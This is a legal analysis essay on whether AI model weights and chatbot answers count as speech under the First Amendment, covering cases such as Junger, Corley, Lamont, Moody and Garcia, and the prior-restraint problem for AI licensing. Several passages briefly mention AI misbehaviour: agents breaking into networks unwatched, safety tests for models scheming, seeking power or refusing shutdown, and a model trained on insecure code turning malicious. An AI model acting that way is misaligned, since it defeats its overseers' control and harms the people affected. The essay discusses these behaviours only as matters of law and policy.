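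Rozenshtein also answers the data argument by looking at how people use weights. He grants that a reader can learn as little from a seismograph's raw output as from weights, and that the First Amendment may protect that output anyway. But scientists keep seismograph readings as a description of the earth, whereas people mostly obtain weights to run them. Calling the file data does not avoid this objection. Defense Distributed described its gun files as "mere information stores", but the Third Circuit still asked what people did with them.

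**Weights as a record of choices.** *AI + 1A* (Barthold, 2026) argues that AI companies make expressive choices when they select training data, set a model's goals and design its guardrails. It relies on *Moody v. NetChoice*, in which the Supreme Court discussed social media companies' right to decide what appears in their feeds. *The First Amendment Argument Anthropic Didn't Make* (Özden, 2026) points more specifically to the "constitution" of values that Anthropic's employees write and train Claude to follow. It discusses this alongside *303 Creative*, in which the Supreme Court called a designer's custom wedding websites "pure speech" because they would contain original words and art that celebrated the couple.

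Barthold's paper is about the answers that models give, and the argument fits answers better than weights. A reader of a wedding website sees the designer's words, whereas someone who downloads a model sees a list of numbers and would learn far more about the developer's values from reading the model's constitution. Many products also reflect their makers' choices. Krause observes that building a working car engine is not inherently expressive, though engineers make thousands of decisions in building one. The argument would be strongest against a law that dictated the choices themselves, such as one requiring developers to train out a political opinion before releasing the weights.

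The scientific dialogue that the letter's signers had in mind is probably the strongest ground for First Amendment coverage of model weights, because it does not require anyone to find a message in the numbers. If a lab reports that a small model has learned to do arithmetic in an odd way, other researchers can use the weights to rerun the experiments, try new ones and publish a correction. The Ninth Circuit relied on similar evidence about cryptographers in *Bernstein*. Abundance Institute's *Public Interest Comment* (2024) goes further and argues that the First Amendment limits the government's power to restrict both the publication and the use of open models.

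Kerr's padlock example raises a problem here too. A biologist may send a colleague a strain of bacteria to check a result, but being useful in a scientific argument does not make the bacteria speech. Someone who argues that weights are speech can reply, with some force, that weights are purely information and can be printed in a book, unlike bacteria. But a computer file for making a gun can be printed in a book as well. A researcher would have a stronger argument with evidence that colleagues in the field routinely exchange weights to argue about findings. Such evidence would have little bearing on a company that releases a model to win customers.

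### Does it count if people need tools to read them?

Rozenshtein wrote that a model is impossible to understand without running it or using "sophisticated computational analysis". Researchers in *interpretability*, the study of what happens inside a model, do both. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Anthropic researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas. They found that the model represented Texas internally before it answered Austin. When they replaced the internal pattern for Texas with the one for California, the model answered Sacramento.

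That is much more than an engineer could learn from reading the numbers directly, and it makes it hard to defend any claim that weights contain nothing humans can understand. But it is still very different from reading source code. The researchers studied the model's activity on particular prompts, using a simplified stand-in for the model, and said that the method gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Rozenshtein's sentence is still accurate, since it made an exception for this sort of analysis, but the research has weakened his conclusion that weights are unsuitable for communication even among experts.

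It would be strange to deny something First Amendment coverage just because people need a tool to understand it. Nobody can read the magnetic pattern on a cassette, but a ban on selling recorded speeches would restrict speech. In *Bartnicki v. Vopper* (2001), the Supreme Court treated handing over a tape of a phone call like handing over a pamphlet, because the purpose was to let the recipient know what the callers had said. In an even closer example, the Second Circuit said in *Corley* that a novel written entirely in ones and zeros would have the same constitutional status as one in English.

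However, the novelist and the callers had said something, and the machine only reproduces it. No one at Anthropic wrote the step from Dallas to Texas into Claude. Training produced it, and the researchers had to discover it. If being readable with tools were enough to make something speech, Kerr's padlock would also be speech, because an X-ray machine can reveal its mechanism.

It is probably most sensible to treat tools for examining weights as evidence of how people use a particular file. A lab that publishes weights so that others can look for such a mechanism is conveying facts, even if it did not write them, just as someone who publishes seismograph readings is. If nobody outside the company examines a model, the fact that someone could does not distinguish it from any other object. The argument for free speech coverage should therefore get stronger as the tools improve and more people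 use them, but mostly for models that people study. *Openness and Transparency in AI Provide Significant Benefits for Society* cites research finding that auditors with access to a model's weights and internal activity can interpret it more thoroughly, so at least some of this use exists.

### A university lab and a frontier company

Suppose a university lab trains a small model to study how models learn arithmetic. It posts a paper, the Python code that trained the model, and the weights. A company posts the weights of a frontier model without a paper or training code. A new law forbids posting any of these without permission.

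The paper is ordinary scientific writing, so the First Amendment covers it in every circuit, and no court would need the cases about computer code to reach that conclusion.

The training code is also an easy case under *Junger*, because the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment covers source code. The weights are harder because *Junger*'s holding is only about source code. Its reasoning might extend to them, since weights can be a means of exchanging information about computing. But the court compared source code to a musical score, which trained musicians can read, and people can't learn to read weights that way. A judge could rule either way, but the ruling would probably apply equally to the lab and the company, because the Sixth Circuit did not ask how anyone actually used the code.

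Under *Corley*, whether code is speech depends on whom the developer is addressing. The lab wrote its training code partly for other programmers, so the code is speech. It also posted its weights for other researchers, who can learn from them with the right software, so a court could reasonably treat the weights as speech too. The government would answer that the weights themselves are addressed only to a computer, and communication addressed only to a computer is never protected speech in the Second Circuit.

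Most people who download the company's weights want to run the model. Under *Corley*, a program can be speech to its user if it gives the user something to think about. A chatbot that explains the causes of the First World War does this, but the trading program in *Vartuli* did not, because its customers were supposed to simply follow its instructions. The same weights that run the chatbot can also run an agent that moves files between servers with nobody watching. The First Amendment might therefore cover one use of the file and not the other, even though the company posted the file only once and the law stops both uses.

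The Third Circuit would ask for facts on each of its five factors. For the three files that are in doubt, the facts might look like this:

| Factor | Lab's training code | Lab's weights | Company's weights alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical nature | Source code in Python | Numbers, closer to object code | Numbers, and far more of them |
| How people use it | They read it, change it and run it | They repeat the paper's experiments and study the model's internals | They mostly build products with it, though some study it |
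| Who communicates with whom | Researchers with other researchers | Researchers with other researchers, with the help of software | Mainly the company with its customers' computers |
| Purpose | To train the model and record the method | To let others check the paper, and to run the model | To do whatever work users give it |
| What it communicates | How the lab trained the model | What the training produced, and whether the paper describes it correctly | Little that the company has identified |

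The lab's code should pass comfortably if the lab supplies these facts rather than just asserting that code is speech. Its weights would probably survive a motion to dismiss. The file's technical nature counts against the lab, but at that stage a judge has to accept the lab's factual account of how researchers use the file. The company would probably fail with a bare complaint like Defense Distributed's. It could do better by describing the choices that went into training or by finding researchers who study the model, and it might then get coverage for that use.

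Adding a paper would strengthen the company's argument that the weights are speech only if the paper gave people a reason to look at them. If outsiders can use the weights to test a technical report's claims, the weights become part of a scientific exchange. A page of marketing would not help the argument, just as adding a slogan to a pistol frame would not make the frame speech.

The code and the weights get different answers mainly because people can read code directly, while the two sets of weights get different answers because of who uses them and for what. The lab's file might qualify as speech even under Rozenshtein's test, which is whether the expressive function outweighs the practical one, because a tiny model that does sums badly has almost no practical function. He would presumably reply that researchers still have to run it. But they run it to check whether the paper is right,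 and that use is hard to call unrelated to the exchange of ideas.

Coverage would then only require the government to justify its law. If the law targeted what weights can do rather than any message, a court would probably apply intermediate scrutiny, as in *Junger* and *Corley*. Under *Junger*, the government must show that the harms it fears are "real, not merely conjectural", in a passage that CDT quotes. It is hard to imagine such harms from the arithmetic model. Anyone with the lab's code, data and a modest computer could train a similar model, so a ban on the weights alone would achieve almost nothing. The government would have a much better case for restricting a frontier model that can break into computer networks, and a competitor could not cheaply recreate those weights from a paper. Coverage is therefore most useful to the developer whose model is least dangerous. The frontier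 company might establish that its weights are covered and still have to take the file down, as Corley did.

So it matters who sues first. In *The Once And Future Fable #5*, thezvi quotes the policy writer Dean W. Ball asking which facts would best show that creating, distributing and using frontier AI is protected expression, and who outside the labs could bring the case. In a case about weights, a university researcher with a small model and a published paper would be a much more sympathetic plaintiff than a frontier lab. But a ruling for that researcher might not protect the frontier models Ball is concerned with, especially if the court considers how a model is actually used.

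## Is there a right to use a model and read its answers?

A court could hold that model weights are not speech and still have to decide a free-speech claim about the model's answers. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down a California law restricting the sale of violent video games to minors, because games convey ideas to their players through characters, dialogue and plot. A model's answers also convey ideas to their readers, whether the model is hosted or downloaded.

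In a March 2026 paper for the think tank TechFreedom, Corbin Barthold gives two arguments for protecting a model's answers under the First Amendment. One is based on the reader's right to receive information, and the other on the developer's right to make editorial choices. He thinks the first is stronger. Someone who dislikes large technology companies can also accept it without granting those companies any rights.

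### The reader's right to receive information

In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a federal law that let the Post Office hold back communist propaganda from abroad until the addressee returned a postcard asking for it. The Court held that this requirement violated Corliss Lamont's rights as a reader of the *Peking Review*. The case is probably the most useful precedent for chatbots, because the decision did not depend on whether the publishers in Beijing had any First Amendment rights. At a September panel held by the Congressional Internet Caucus Academy (2026), Barthold made the same point by saying that Americans have a right to read Aristotle even though he has no rights in America.

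Two of the other cases Barthold cites help his argument less. *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969) overturned a man's conviction for keeping obscene films at home, and *Packingham v. North Carolina* (2017) struck down a law that kept registered sex offenders off social media. Barthold concedes that *Stanley* rests partly on the privacy of the home and that *Packingham* is a strange case, somewhat tied to its facts.

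A regulator might reply that people have a right to receive only what is left after the government has regulated the source. Barthold answers with *Smith v. California* (1959), which concerned a Los Angeles bookseller convicted for having an obscene book in his shop. The Court reasoned that a bookseller liable for every book on the shelves would stock fewer books, so the public would lose access to lawful ones too. Similarly, a developer that faces heavy penalties for a few kinds of answer has a reason to train its model to refuse anything close to them.

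A harder problem is that a person wrote all the material in these cases. Barthold answers that the effect on the reader matters, not the origin of the text. Taken literally, that goes too far. Virginia has long banned radar detectors, which give drivers accurate information about nearby police, and few people would call this censorship. But a chatbot is much closer to the *Peking Review* than to a radar detector. It answers in sentences, often about politics or medicine, that a reader can question and reject, and a government that controlled those sentences could steer public opinion. In Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech*, one advocate of protection imagines a rule that chatbots may recognize only two genders. Such a rule would be censorship even if no human had written the answers.

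### The developer's editorial choices

The second route relies on *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), which concerned Florida and Texas laws limiting how social media companies could moderate posts. A majority of the Supreme Court explained that choosing and arranging other people's posts is expressive, like editing a newspaper or organizing a parade. This was guidance for the lower courts, which the Court told to reconsider both cases because they had not analyzed the challenges properly.

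Barthold extends this to the choices that go into building a model. His best example is Google's Gemini, which for a short time in early 2024 drew Nazis as Black and Vikings as Asian. People were angry because they thought the pictures expressed Google's opinions. *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment* (Paradis, 2024) reports that Google appears to have been rewriting users' requests behind the scenes to add diversity, so its engineers had more or less chosen the feature that people objected to. The episode shows that an output can carry a developer's message, but it is weak evidence that outputs nobody at Google ever considered, such as a bread recipe, do the same.

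Justice Amy Coney Barrett raised a similar doubt in a separate opinion in *Moody*, asking whether a human being with First Amendment rights has made an expressive choice if a company lets an AI decide which posts are hateful. Barthold replies that Jackson Pollock did not know exactly where his paint would land, and that judges have no sensible way to measure how much human choice is enough. He also cites *Hurley* (1995), in which the Court protected the organizers of a Boston parade even though they let almost anyone join. The point about measurement is the most convincing. *Hurley* helps less because the organizers brought together marchers who had their own messages, while a chatbot composes new sentences with no human author.

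Courts have not settled how far *Moody* extends, even for social media. Techdirt's *Federal Court Rules That Blocking Speech Is Protected By The First Amendment* (2026) criticizes an August ruling from San Jose that protected companies' decisions to block content but not their decisions to recommend it. If another court applied that distinction to chatbots, the First Amendment might protect a developer's refusals but not its model's answers.

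The editorial argument is strongest for the documents in which developers set out a model's values, such as Anthropic's constitution for Claude. *Who Writes the AI Constitution?* (Nicolas McMullan and Kevin Frazier, 2026) calls these documents the "highest-leverage point" for alignment, the effort to make models act as their developers intend, but warns that regulating their contents raises First Amendment problems. Barrett's doubt hardly applies to them, since people write them in ordinary prose to explain what they value. A law that dictated a paragraph of one would tell the developer what to say. Requiring a model to accept a shutdown command, and testing whether it does, would be much easier to defend because the developer could still write whatever it liked.

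The government also has more freedom as a customer. A July 2025 executive order requires the language models that federal agencies use to be neutral and free of "ideological dogmas". Barthold thinks that this might be constitutional because it covers only the government's own models, but that imposing the same requirement on every model would be unconstitutional.

### The argument that nobody is speaking

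Peter Salib, a law professor, argues in the Washington University Law Review that a model's answers are not protected speech because nobody with First Amendment rights communicates through them. In his view, the model has no rights, and the answer is not the user's speech because the user asked in order to hear something new. The answer is not the developer's speech either, because the developer built a system that can produce almost any statement, including ones its engineers have never thought about or would reject.

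Salib uses this point to distinguish a chatbot from a video game, whose designer decides what story to tell. He compares the developer to a parent, whose child's remarks are not the parent's speech. Developers do adjust a model's behavior by training it on people's ratings of its answers, but he likens this to teaching a child good values. The training makes bad answers rarer without determining what the model will say next. In his view, corporate ownership doesn't change the analysis, because a company's speech rights derive from those of the people in it, and none of them has spoken.

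Salib is concerned about safety. Nobody can predict a model's answers by inspecting its weights, so he thinks an effective law has to test the answers themselves and impose consequences before a dangerous one causes a catastrophe. If the answers were fully protected, such a law might have to pass strict scrutiny or the test from *Brandenburg v. Ohio*. *Brandenburg* lets the government punish people for advocating crime only if they intend to cause it imminently and are likely to succeed. Instructions for making a virus could be deadly a year after someone reads them, and harm that far off is not imminent.

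He probably overstates this danger. Paradis, who wants strict scrutiny for laws aimed at language models themselves, notes that appeals courts have given the government considerable room to punish people for giving instructions on making illegal drugs or carrying out a contract killing. He thinks existing doctrine would support a law against AI systems producing such instructions. The two scholars disagree about what a language model is, but both would let the government forbid the most dangerous answers.

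Salib would still give a model's answers some protection. If courts treat them as the words of a speaker who has no rights but whom Americans have an interest in hearing, he says the government needs only a "legitimate" and "bona fide" interest to justify a restriction. If courts treat a model as a tool for writing, intermediate scrutiny applies. He expects rules against deadly outputs to survive easily, rules against falsehoods to need careful drafting, and rules against bigoted outputs to be the hardest to defend.

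The first of those standards seems too low. Its wording echoes *Kleindienst v. Mandel* (1972), in which the Supreme Court let the government keep out a Belgian Marxist whom American academics had invited to speak. The Court deferred to the government largely because the case was about immigration. In *Lamont*, where the foreign speech was already in the mail, it struck the law down. A chatbot's answer to an American user is more like the mail in *Lamont* than the visa in *Mandel*. Salib is more persuasive than Barthold about who is speaking, at least for ordinary answers that no engineer foresaw. But this mainly weakens Barthold's second route, because the reader's right does not depend on the developer having said anything.

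### *Garcia v. Character Technologies* and later cases

Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in 2024 after becoming attached to a Character.AI chatbot that played a queen from *Game of Thrones*. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company and Google. The defendants asked the court to dismiss the case, partly on First Amendment grounds, before the judge had any evidence to consider.

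In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway let most of the lawsuit proceed. She ruled that the company could assert its users' right to receive the chatbot's output. But she wrote that she was "not prepared" to hold that the output was speech "at this stage", the Free Speech Center reports. This limited how much the ruling on users' rights helped the company, which was relying on the right to receive speech "regardless of its source", according to an analysis from AEI, a think tank.

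Conway cited Barrett's question in *Moody* and complained that the defendants had not explained why words that a language model strings together are speech. The law professor Eric Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, replies that words strung together are speech by definition, and that the judge could have asked who the speaker was. He suspects that the defendants deliberately avoided this question by talking only about listeners, because calling themselves publishers might have hurt them in a defamation case. Any developer that takes Barthold's second route, claiming a model's answers as its own speech to defeat a regulation, will find it harder to disown them when somebody sues over a false one.

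The judge also let Garcia's product-liability claims proceed over defects in the app, such as the lack of age checks, but not over the ideas in the conversations. Goldman considers this distinction illusory because an app's design is part of its expression. Still, a court might use it to uphold some safety rules without deciding whether chatbot answers are speech.

No higher court reviewed the order. FIRE's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* explains that a defendant in federal court has no automatic right to appeal immediately when a judge refuses to dismiss a case. In January 2026 the parties agreed to settle, and the court dismissed the lawsuit, giving them 90 days to finalize the deal or reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). The order is one trial judge's preliminary view and binds no other court. The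 title of the law firm Akin's summary, *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot*, overstates what the order decided.

No appeals court appears to have settled the question since. A widow suing OpenAI over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University alleges that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack. OpenAI asked a federal court in September 2026 to dismiss the case, and she has responded that the First Amendment does not protect the company's conduct, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes separate suits that eight state attorneys general announced against OpenAI on October 14. Any of these cases could force a judge to decide the question Conway left open.

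### One answer, a whole model, or some of its users

People who argue about restricting AI often run together three different restrictions. The government can forbid one kind of answer, ban a whole model, or keep some people from using it. They raise different problems under each theory:

| Restriction | Reader's right | Developer's editorial choices | Salib's view |
|---|---|---|---|
| One kind of answer | Strict scrutiny, because the rule depends on content | Strict scrutiny, because the government is telling an editor what to leave out | A legitimate interest may be enough, and deadly outputs are the easiest case |
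| A whole model | Readers lose lawful answers along with dangerous ones, and the test depends on the government's reason | Strict scrutiny if the objection is to the model's values, and probably intermediate if it is to the model's abilities | Intermediate scrutiny, if the model is a tool for speech |
| Some people | Strongest for the people excluded | Weaker, because the model is unchanged and only its audience shrinks | The excluded people's interest in listening counts, but under a lenient test |

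A ban on explaining how to make a nerve agent would be content-based, but it might well survive strict scrutiny because the danger is grave and the ban would restrict almost no other speech. A New York bill, S7263, shows how a ban on one kind of answer can be too broad. It would bar chatbots from giving substantive advice that amounts to practicing law, medicine or several other professions without a license. Barthold objects that this could stop a chatbot from explaining a statute or surveying the treatments for a disease.

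The first big test may come from Minnesota, where a law in effect since August 1 makes companies liable if they let users generate realistic images that add nudity to a photo of an identifiable person. Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026) gives the maximum penalty as $500,000. Elon Musk's xAI sued, and a trial judge refused to block the law, mainly because the company had waited nearly three months to sue and had not shown irreparable harm, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*. On October 2 the Eighth Circuit put the law on hold while xAI appeals. Its one-sentence order gave no reasons, so the court's view of AI output as speech is unknown.

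MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026) reports that xAI says its image generator already has "rigorous protections" against nudified photos. If so, the company is presumably worried about the images that get past them, which puts it in much the same position as the bookseller in *Smith*. Mike Masnick of Techdirt, who has no sympathy for Musk or nudification apps, thinks Minnesota drafted the law far too broadly.

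If the government banned a whole model because its answers favored the opposition, the ban would almost certainly fail under either route. A ban imposed because the model can break into computer networks is a harder case. A court would probably call that reason content-neutral and apply intermediate scrutiny, as the Supreme Court was willing to do in *Packingham*. The North Carolina law in that case failed even that test because it cut people off from so much of the internet. A ban on one model is easier to justify because readers can still ask another model their questions.

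*TikTok v. Garland* (2025) is a worse precedent for readers. The Court assumed the First Amendment applied, but upheld a law that would close an app with about 170 million American users unless its Chinese owner sold it. It found the government's concern about China collecting Americans' data sufficient to justify the law. Barthold says the ruling quickly became an embarrassment. The ruling also weakens Paradis's prediction, made six months earlier, that any law targeting the size, development or dissemination of language models would face strict scrutiny. A government with a convincing reason unrelated to the content of a model's answers could probably withhold the model entirely.

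When a law bars only some people from using a model, other people's access doesn't help them. Bills in Minnesota, Virginia and Congress would keep minors from using "companion" chatbots with human-like features. Barthold expects such laws to fail because *Brown* gave minors strong rights of their own, but recent decisions make that less certain. In 2025 the Supreme Court allowed age checks on pornography sites, and in June 2026 the Sixth Circuit upheld Ohio's limits on minors' use of social media, a ruling that Techdirt blames on moral panic.

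Excluding people by nationality raises a separate issue, because the First Amendment does not protect foreigners abroad but generally protects those living in the United States. The June 2026 order against Anthropic's models covered both groups, and in practice American customers also lost access.

### Agents that act

The right to receive information requires someone to receive it, which may not be the case when a model works as an agent. An agent is a model connected to tools so that it can carry out tasks. It may produce thousands of lines of text that no one reads, because their purpose is to make other computers move files or place orders. On the Congressional Internet Caucus Academy panel, Kate Ruane of CDT asked how the First Amendment could apply to an AI that buys the wrong airline ticket. Barthold, who finds chatbots fairly straightforward, agreed that agents are more complicated.

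According to Techdirt, the Ninth Circuit ruled in August 2026 that when an agent gets into a computer system, the one "accessing" it under federal hacking law is a person, not the agent. The decision concerned a statute rather than speech, but it treats an agent's actions as something a person did with a tool. The Second Circuit took a similar view of software in *Vartuli*, where customers were supposed to follow a trading program without thinking. A developer would have a weak argument that a break-in is protected speech because the agent typed its commands in words.

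If the same agent drafts a letter to a senator, its user is plainly writing and reading. Barthold even claims a right to watch AI agents talk to one another on Moltbook, a social network built for them. If nobody directed the agents, their posts might be no one's speech, but a law against reading them would still look much like the postcard rule in *Lamont*.

If the government fears that a hosted model will break into networks by itself, it has a narrower option than a ban. It could require the provider to disconnect the model's tools and leave the chatbot running. Where that would work, a ban on the whole model is hard to defend even under intermediate scrutiny, because it restricts far more speech than the danger requires. Disconnecting the tools won't always work, since a user can copy attack code out of a chat window and run it by hand.

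## When is a license requirement a prior restraint?

Two lines of cases would bear on a law that made developers get a license before releasing a model. In one, the government learns what somebody is about to publish and asks a judge to forbid it. In the other, anyone who wants to do something such as show a film or hold a rally must first get permission from an official. Courts allow permit systems far more often than they allow injunctions against newspapers, so an AI licensing law's chances in court depend heavily on which of the two it resembles.

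### Orders against a known publication

In the 1920s, Minnesota let judges shut down any newspaper they found to be "malicious, scandalous and defamatory". Over nine issues in 1927, Jay Near's *Saturday Press* published viciously antisemitic articles claiming that a Jewish gangster controlled gambling and bootlegging in Minneapolis and that the police chief took part in graft. A judge permanently barred Near from publishing that paper or any other of the same kind.

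In *Near v. Minnesota* (1931), the U.S. Supreme Court struck down a Minnesota law under which a publisher could keep printing only if he satisfied a judge that his charges were true and that he had good motives for making them. The Court called this requirement "of the essence of censorship" and reasoned that a state that could impose it could also make every publisher bring proof to an official before going to press. Politicians who thought Near, the publisher, had lied about them could sue him for libel after publication.

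The Court left some exceptions. A government could stop an obscene publication or an incitement to violence, and in wartime it could stop a newspaper from printing the sailing dates of troop ships. Government lawyers have relied on the wartime exception ever since.

In 1971, the Nixon administration asked the courts to stop two newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers. The U.S. Supreme Court's opinion in *New York Times Co. v. United States* is three short paragraphs long and concludes only that the government had not met its "heavy burden". The justices discussed what would meet that burden in their separate opinions. Justice Potter Stewart, joined only by Justice Byron White, wrote that the damage must be "direct, immediate, and irreparable", a formula that Mark and Scher mistakenly credit to the Court as a whole. Lawyers still generally treat his words as the test. Stewart believed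 that the government was right to want some of the documents kept secret, but he could not say that disclosing any of them would surely do such damage.

The formula is very demanding. Publishing the troop ship's sailing date meets it because an enemy who reads the date can sink the ship within days, and the deaths are irreversible. Even there, the enemy has to decide to attack, so "direct" cannot exclude every human choice between the publication and the harm, though it probably excludes a long series of them.

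White added two points that matter for any AI law. He expected the disclosures to do substantial damage, but he would not allow an injunction "at least in the absence" of a statute from Congress authorizing one, so Congress could remove one of his objections by passing a law. He also warned the newspapers that prosecutors might still charge them after they published, so a publisher who defeats an injunction may still be punished for publishing.

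Eight years later, the government did have a statute, the Atomic Energy Act, which forbade people to disclose secret data on nuclear weapons if they had reason to believe it would injure the United States or help a foreign country. In *United States v. Progressive, Inc*, the trial judge, Robert Warren (1979), stopped *The Progressive* from printing Howard Morland's article on the hydrogen bomb. Warren worried that a medium-sized country with its own scientists and industry might get the bomb sooner, because Morland's explanation could give it a "ticket to by-pass blind alleys", though he did not think anyone could build one in a basement by following the article. As an example of a blind alley, he described a French team of the 1930s whose equation for a chain reaction left out the later rounds of fission, an error no physicist noticed for about a year.

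Morland had worked without access to classified documents, and the magazine argued that everything in the article was already public. Warren disagreed, relying partly on the physicist Hans Bethe, who swore that the published literature did not reveal the design Morland described. Warren also saw no reason the public needed the technical details to debate nuclear policy.

The judge held that the government had met Stewart's test, but his own findings make that hard to accept. He found that the article could possibly help some country move faster, while the test requires that publication will surely cause immediate damage. He seems to have been persuaded by what he called the "disparity of risk": a wrong decision against the magazine would restrict speech but could be corrected later, while a wrong decision against the government could lead to a nuclear war. But this argument favors the government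 whenever the feared disaster is large enough, however unlikely. A judge who accepted it could suppress almost any paper that might speed up the development of a dangerous AI system.

The magazine soon asked Warren to lift the order, arguing that the article's three key concepts were by then in the public domain, according to the court's second opinion in *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979). Warren refused, but the government gave up once the information had appeared elsewhere, and *The Progressive* published the article in November 1979, as MTSU's *United States v. Progressive Inc* recounts. An injunction binds only the people it names, so it fails once somebody else knows the secret. White had raised the same doubt about the Pentagon Papers, which many people had already seen. An order against one AI lab's paper would be just as fragile if a second lab had found the same method.

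### Permits for films, news racks and rallies

Ronald Freedman showed the film *Revenge at Daybreak* at his Baltimore theater without first submitting it to Maryland's board of censors. The state admitted that the board would have approved the film, but a court convicted him anyway for not asking. Brennan (1965), in *Freedman v. Maryland*, wrote the Supreme Court's opinion reversing the conviction. The Court did not forbid states to license films. Its concern was that a censor's business is to censor, so a censor may care less about free expression than a judge would. The record in Maryland supported this, since the state's highest court had overruled the board in every reported case. A licensing system for films therefore needed these safeguards:

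1. The censor has to prove that the First Amendment does not protect the film. Maryland had left it to the theater owner to persuade a court that it did.
2. Within a brief period fixed in advance, the censor has to either grant the license or go to court to stop the film. Maryland's board had no deadline, and if it said no, the owner had to sue.
3. Until a judge rules, any ban may only keep things as they are, and only for the shortest fixed period that allows a sound decision. In Maryland, the ban lasted as long as the appeal did.
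4. The courts have to reach a final decision promptly. In the one Maryland case whose length was on record, the first court ruling took four months and the film's final vindication took six.

Brennan said that a theater owner may have too little at stake in any one film to pay for a long lawsuit, so the censor's decision may be final in practice even if the law allows an appeal. He set no rigid time limits, because theaters schedule films well in advance. But in 1968 the U.S. Supreme Court struck down a Chicago film ordinance under which administrative review alone could take 50 to 57 days. Justice William Douglas thought that even a fast and fair censor violated the First Amendment, but only Justice Hugo Black agreed.

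An AI regulator could copy all four safeguards and still lose, for a reason Brennan gave in the Pentagon Papers case. A film board was looking for obscenity, which the First Amendment does not protect, so a short delay was tolerable while a judge decided which films were obscene. Nobody disputed that the Amendment protected the Vietnam history, and Brennan thought even a temporary order against publishing it was unlawful. "Dangerous training methods" and "dangerous weights" are not established categories of unprotected speech. A fair procedure gives a judge time to consider the government's reason for suppression, but the reason still has to be good enough.

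Officials can also abuse a permit system whose rules are too vague. The Ohio city in *City of Lakewood v. Plain Dealer Publishing Co.* (1988) made newspapers apply to the mayor every year for permission to put news racks on the sidewalk. If nothing limits the mayor's reasons for refusing, a newspaper may soften its coverage of him to be safe. If he refuses, it is hard to prove that the coverage was the reason. The Supreme Court therefore let a newspaper challenge such a law as a whole, without first applying and being turned down.

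The Court required less in *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), which concerned permits for large events in public parks. The permit rule applied to political rallies and picnics alike, and officials did not consider what anyone planned to say. Such a content-neutral rule does not need the *Freedman* procedures, but its standards must be clear enough to guide the official, and a court must be able to review the decision effectively.

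### When a permit has too little to do with speech

The prior-restraint cases do not apply to every permit that a speaker needs. *Matthew Green v. DOJ* (Pillard, 2024), a D.C. Circuit opinion from a later stage of the *Green* litigation, concerned the federal ban on breaking the encryption on copyrighted works. Every three years, the Librarian of Congress can exempt certain uses from the ban. Matthew Green, a computer scientist who looks for security flaws, and Andrew Huang, who wanted to sell a device for saving and editing video streams, argued that this made the Librarian a censor. For example, a filmmaker who wanted to quote a protected clip had to hope that the Librarian would exempt that use.

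The court disagreed. Under *Lakewood*, a person can challenge a whole licensing scheme only if it has "a close enough nexus to expression" to create a real threat of censorship. Pillard reasoned that a news rack always distributes speech, whereas people break digital locks for many reasons, such as pirating films or repairing an MRI machine or an alarm clock. She compared the law to a ban on trespassing, which applies to protesters and bird watchers alike. The court also gave weight to the other ways speakers could make their point. For example, a teacher who could not copy a clip could still play the DVD in class.

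The decision still allowed applicants to sue if the Librarian refused them an exemption because of their views. Under an AI licensing law, a developer might likewise have to wait until an agency had treated it unfairly and then prove the unfair treatment, which is much harder than challenging the law on the day it takes effect.

### Mark and Scher's two kinds of restraint

Mark and Scher apply these cases to two policies. The first is to classify AI research, which would let an agency declare certain findings secret even if nobody in government had produced them. Anyone who published them would face the same penalties as for publishing other classified information. The second is what they call approval regulation, under which a developer might need permission to train a model, release its weights, or offer access to it. They call classification a "classic" prior restraint and approval regulation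 an "administrative" one, and they expect approval regulation to do much better in court.

Their precedent for classification is the Atomic Energy Act, which makes some nuclear research secret from the moment of its creation. They point out that classifying information does not by itself restrain anyone. The Pentagon Papers were classified, but the prior restraint began only when the government went to court. They think the government would need hard evidence to satisfy Stewart's test in a case about AI research. The government could already show what a nuclear bomb does, but in September 2025 they wrote that nobody had yet demonstrated comparable destruction by AI.

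They argue that approval regulation should survive because it does not forbid release outright, and a developer that passes the tests gets its license. They would require clear standards, prompt decisions, and access to the courts, and would put the burden on the government to justify any refusal. They warn that a complete moratorium on development would come much closer to a classic prior restraint.

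How strictly a court would review such a law depends on what the tests check for. If they check for conduct, such as a model scheming or seeking power, Mark and Scher hope a court would call them content-neutral and apply intermediate scrutiny. Courts have accepted highway safety and energy conservation as important enough interests under that standard, so preventing an AI catastrophe should qualify. But Mark and Scher go too far in concluding that procedural safeguards would then be unnecessary. *Thomas* exempts a content-neutral permit system from the *Freedman* procedures but still requires clear standards and effective court review.

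Mark and Scher expect strict scrutiny for tests that look for bioweapon instructions, and rely on *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010) for those tests. In that case, the Supreme Court let the government forbid a group from teaching conflict resolution to two designated terrorist organizations, without requiring proof that either was about to attack the United States. Mark and Scher infer that the government's interest in preventing a danger can be compelling before the danger materializes. That inference is fair, but the case differs greatly from model release. It concerned a criminal law, not a license. The Court also stressed that people remained free to speak independently of the listed organizations, and a developer who posts weights for anyone to download is not working with a terrorist group.

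Mark and Scher also consider an objection to their own proposal, that safety tests might change what models say on unrelated subjects. Researchers have found that a model trained to write insecure code can become malicious in conversations unrelated to code, and safety training can worsen a model's political slant. A law that tested only for weapons knowledge might therefore push developers to change a model's other answers. Mark and Scher expect a better understanding of models to reduce this problem. They may be right, but a court would have to judge the law by its effect on the models that existed at the time.

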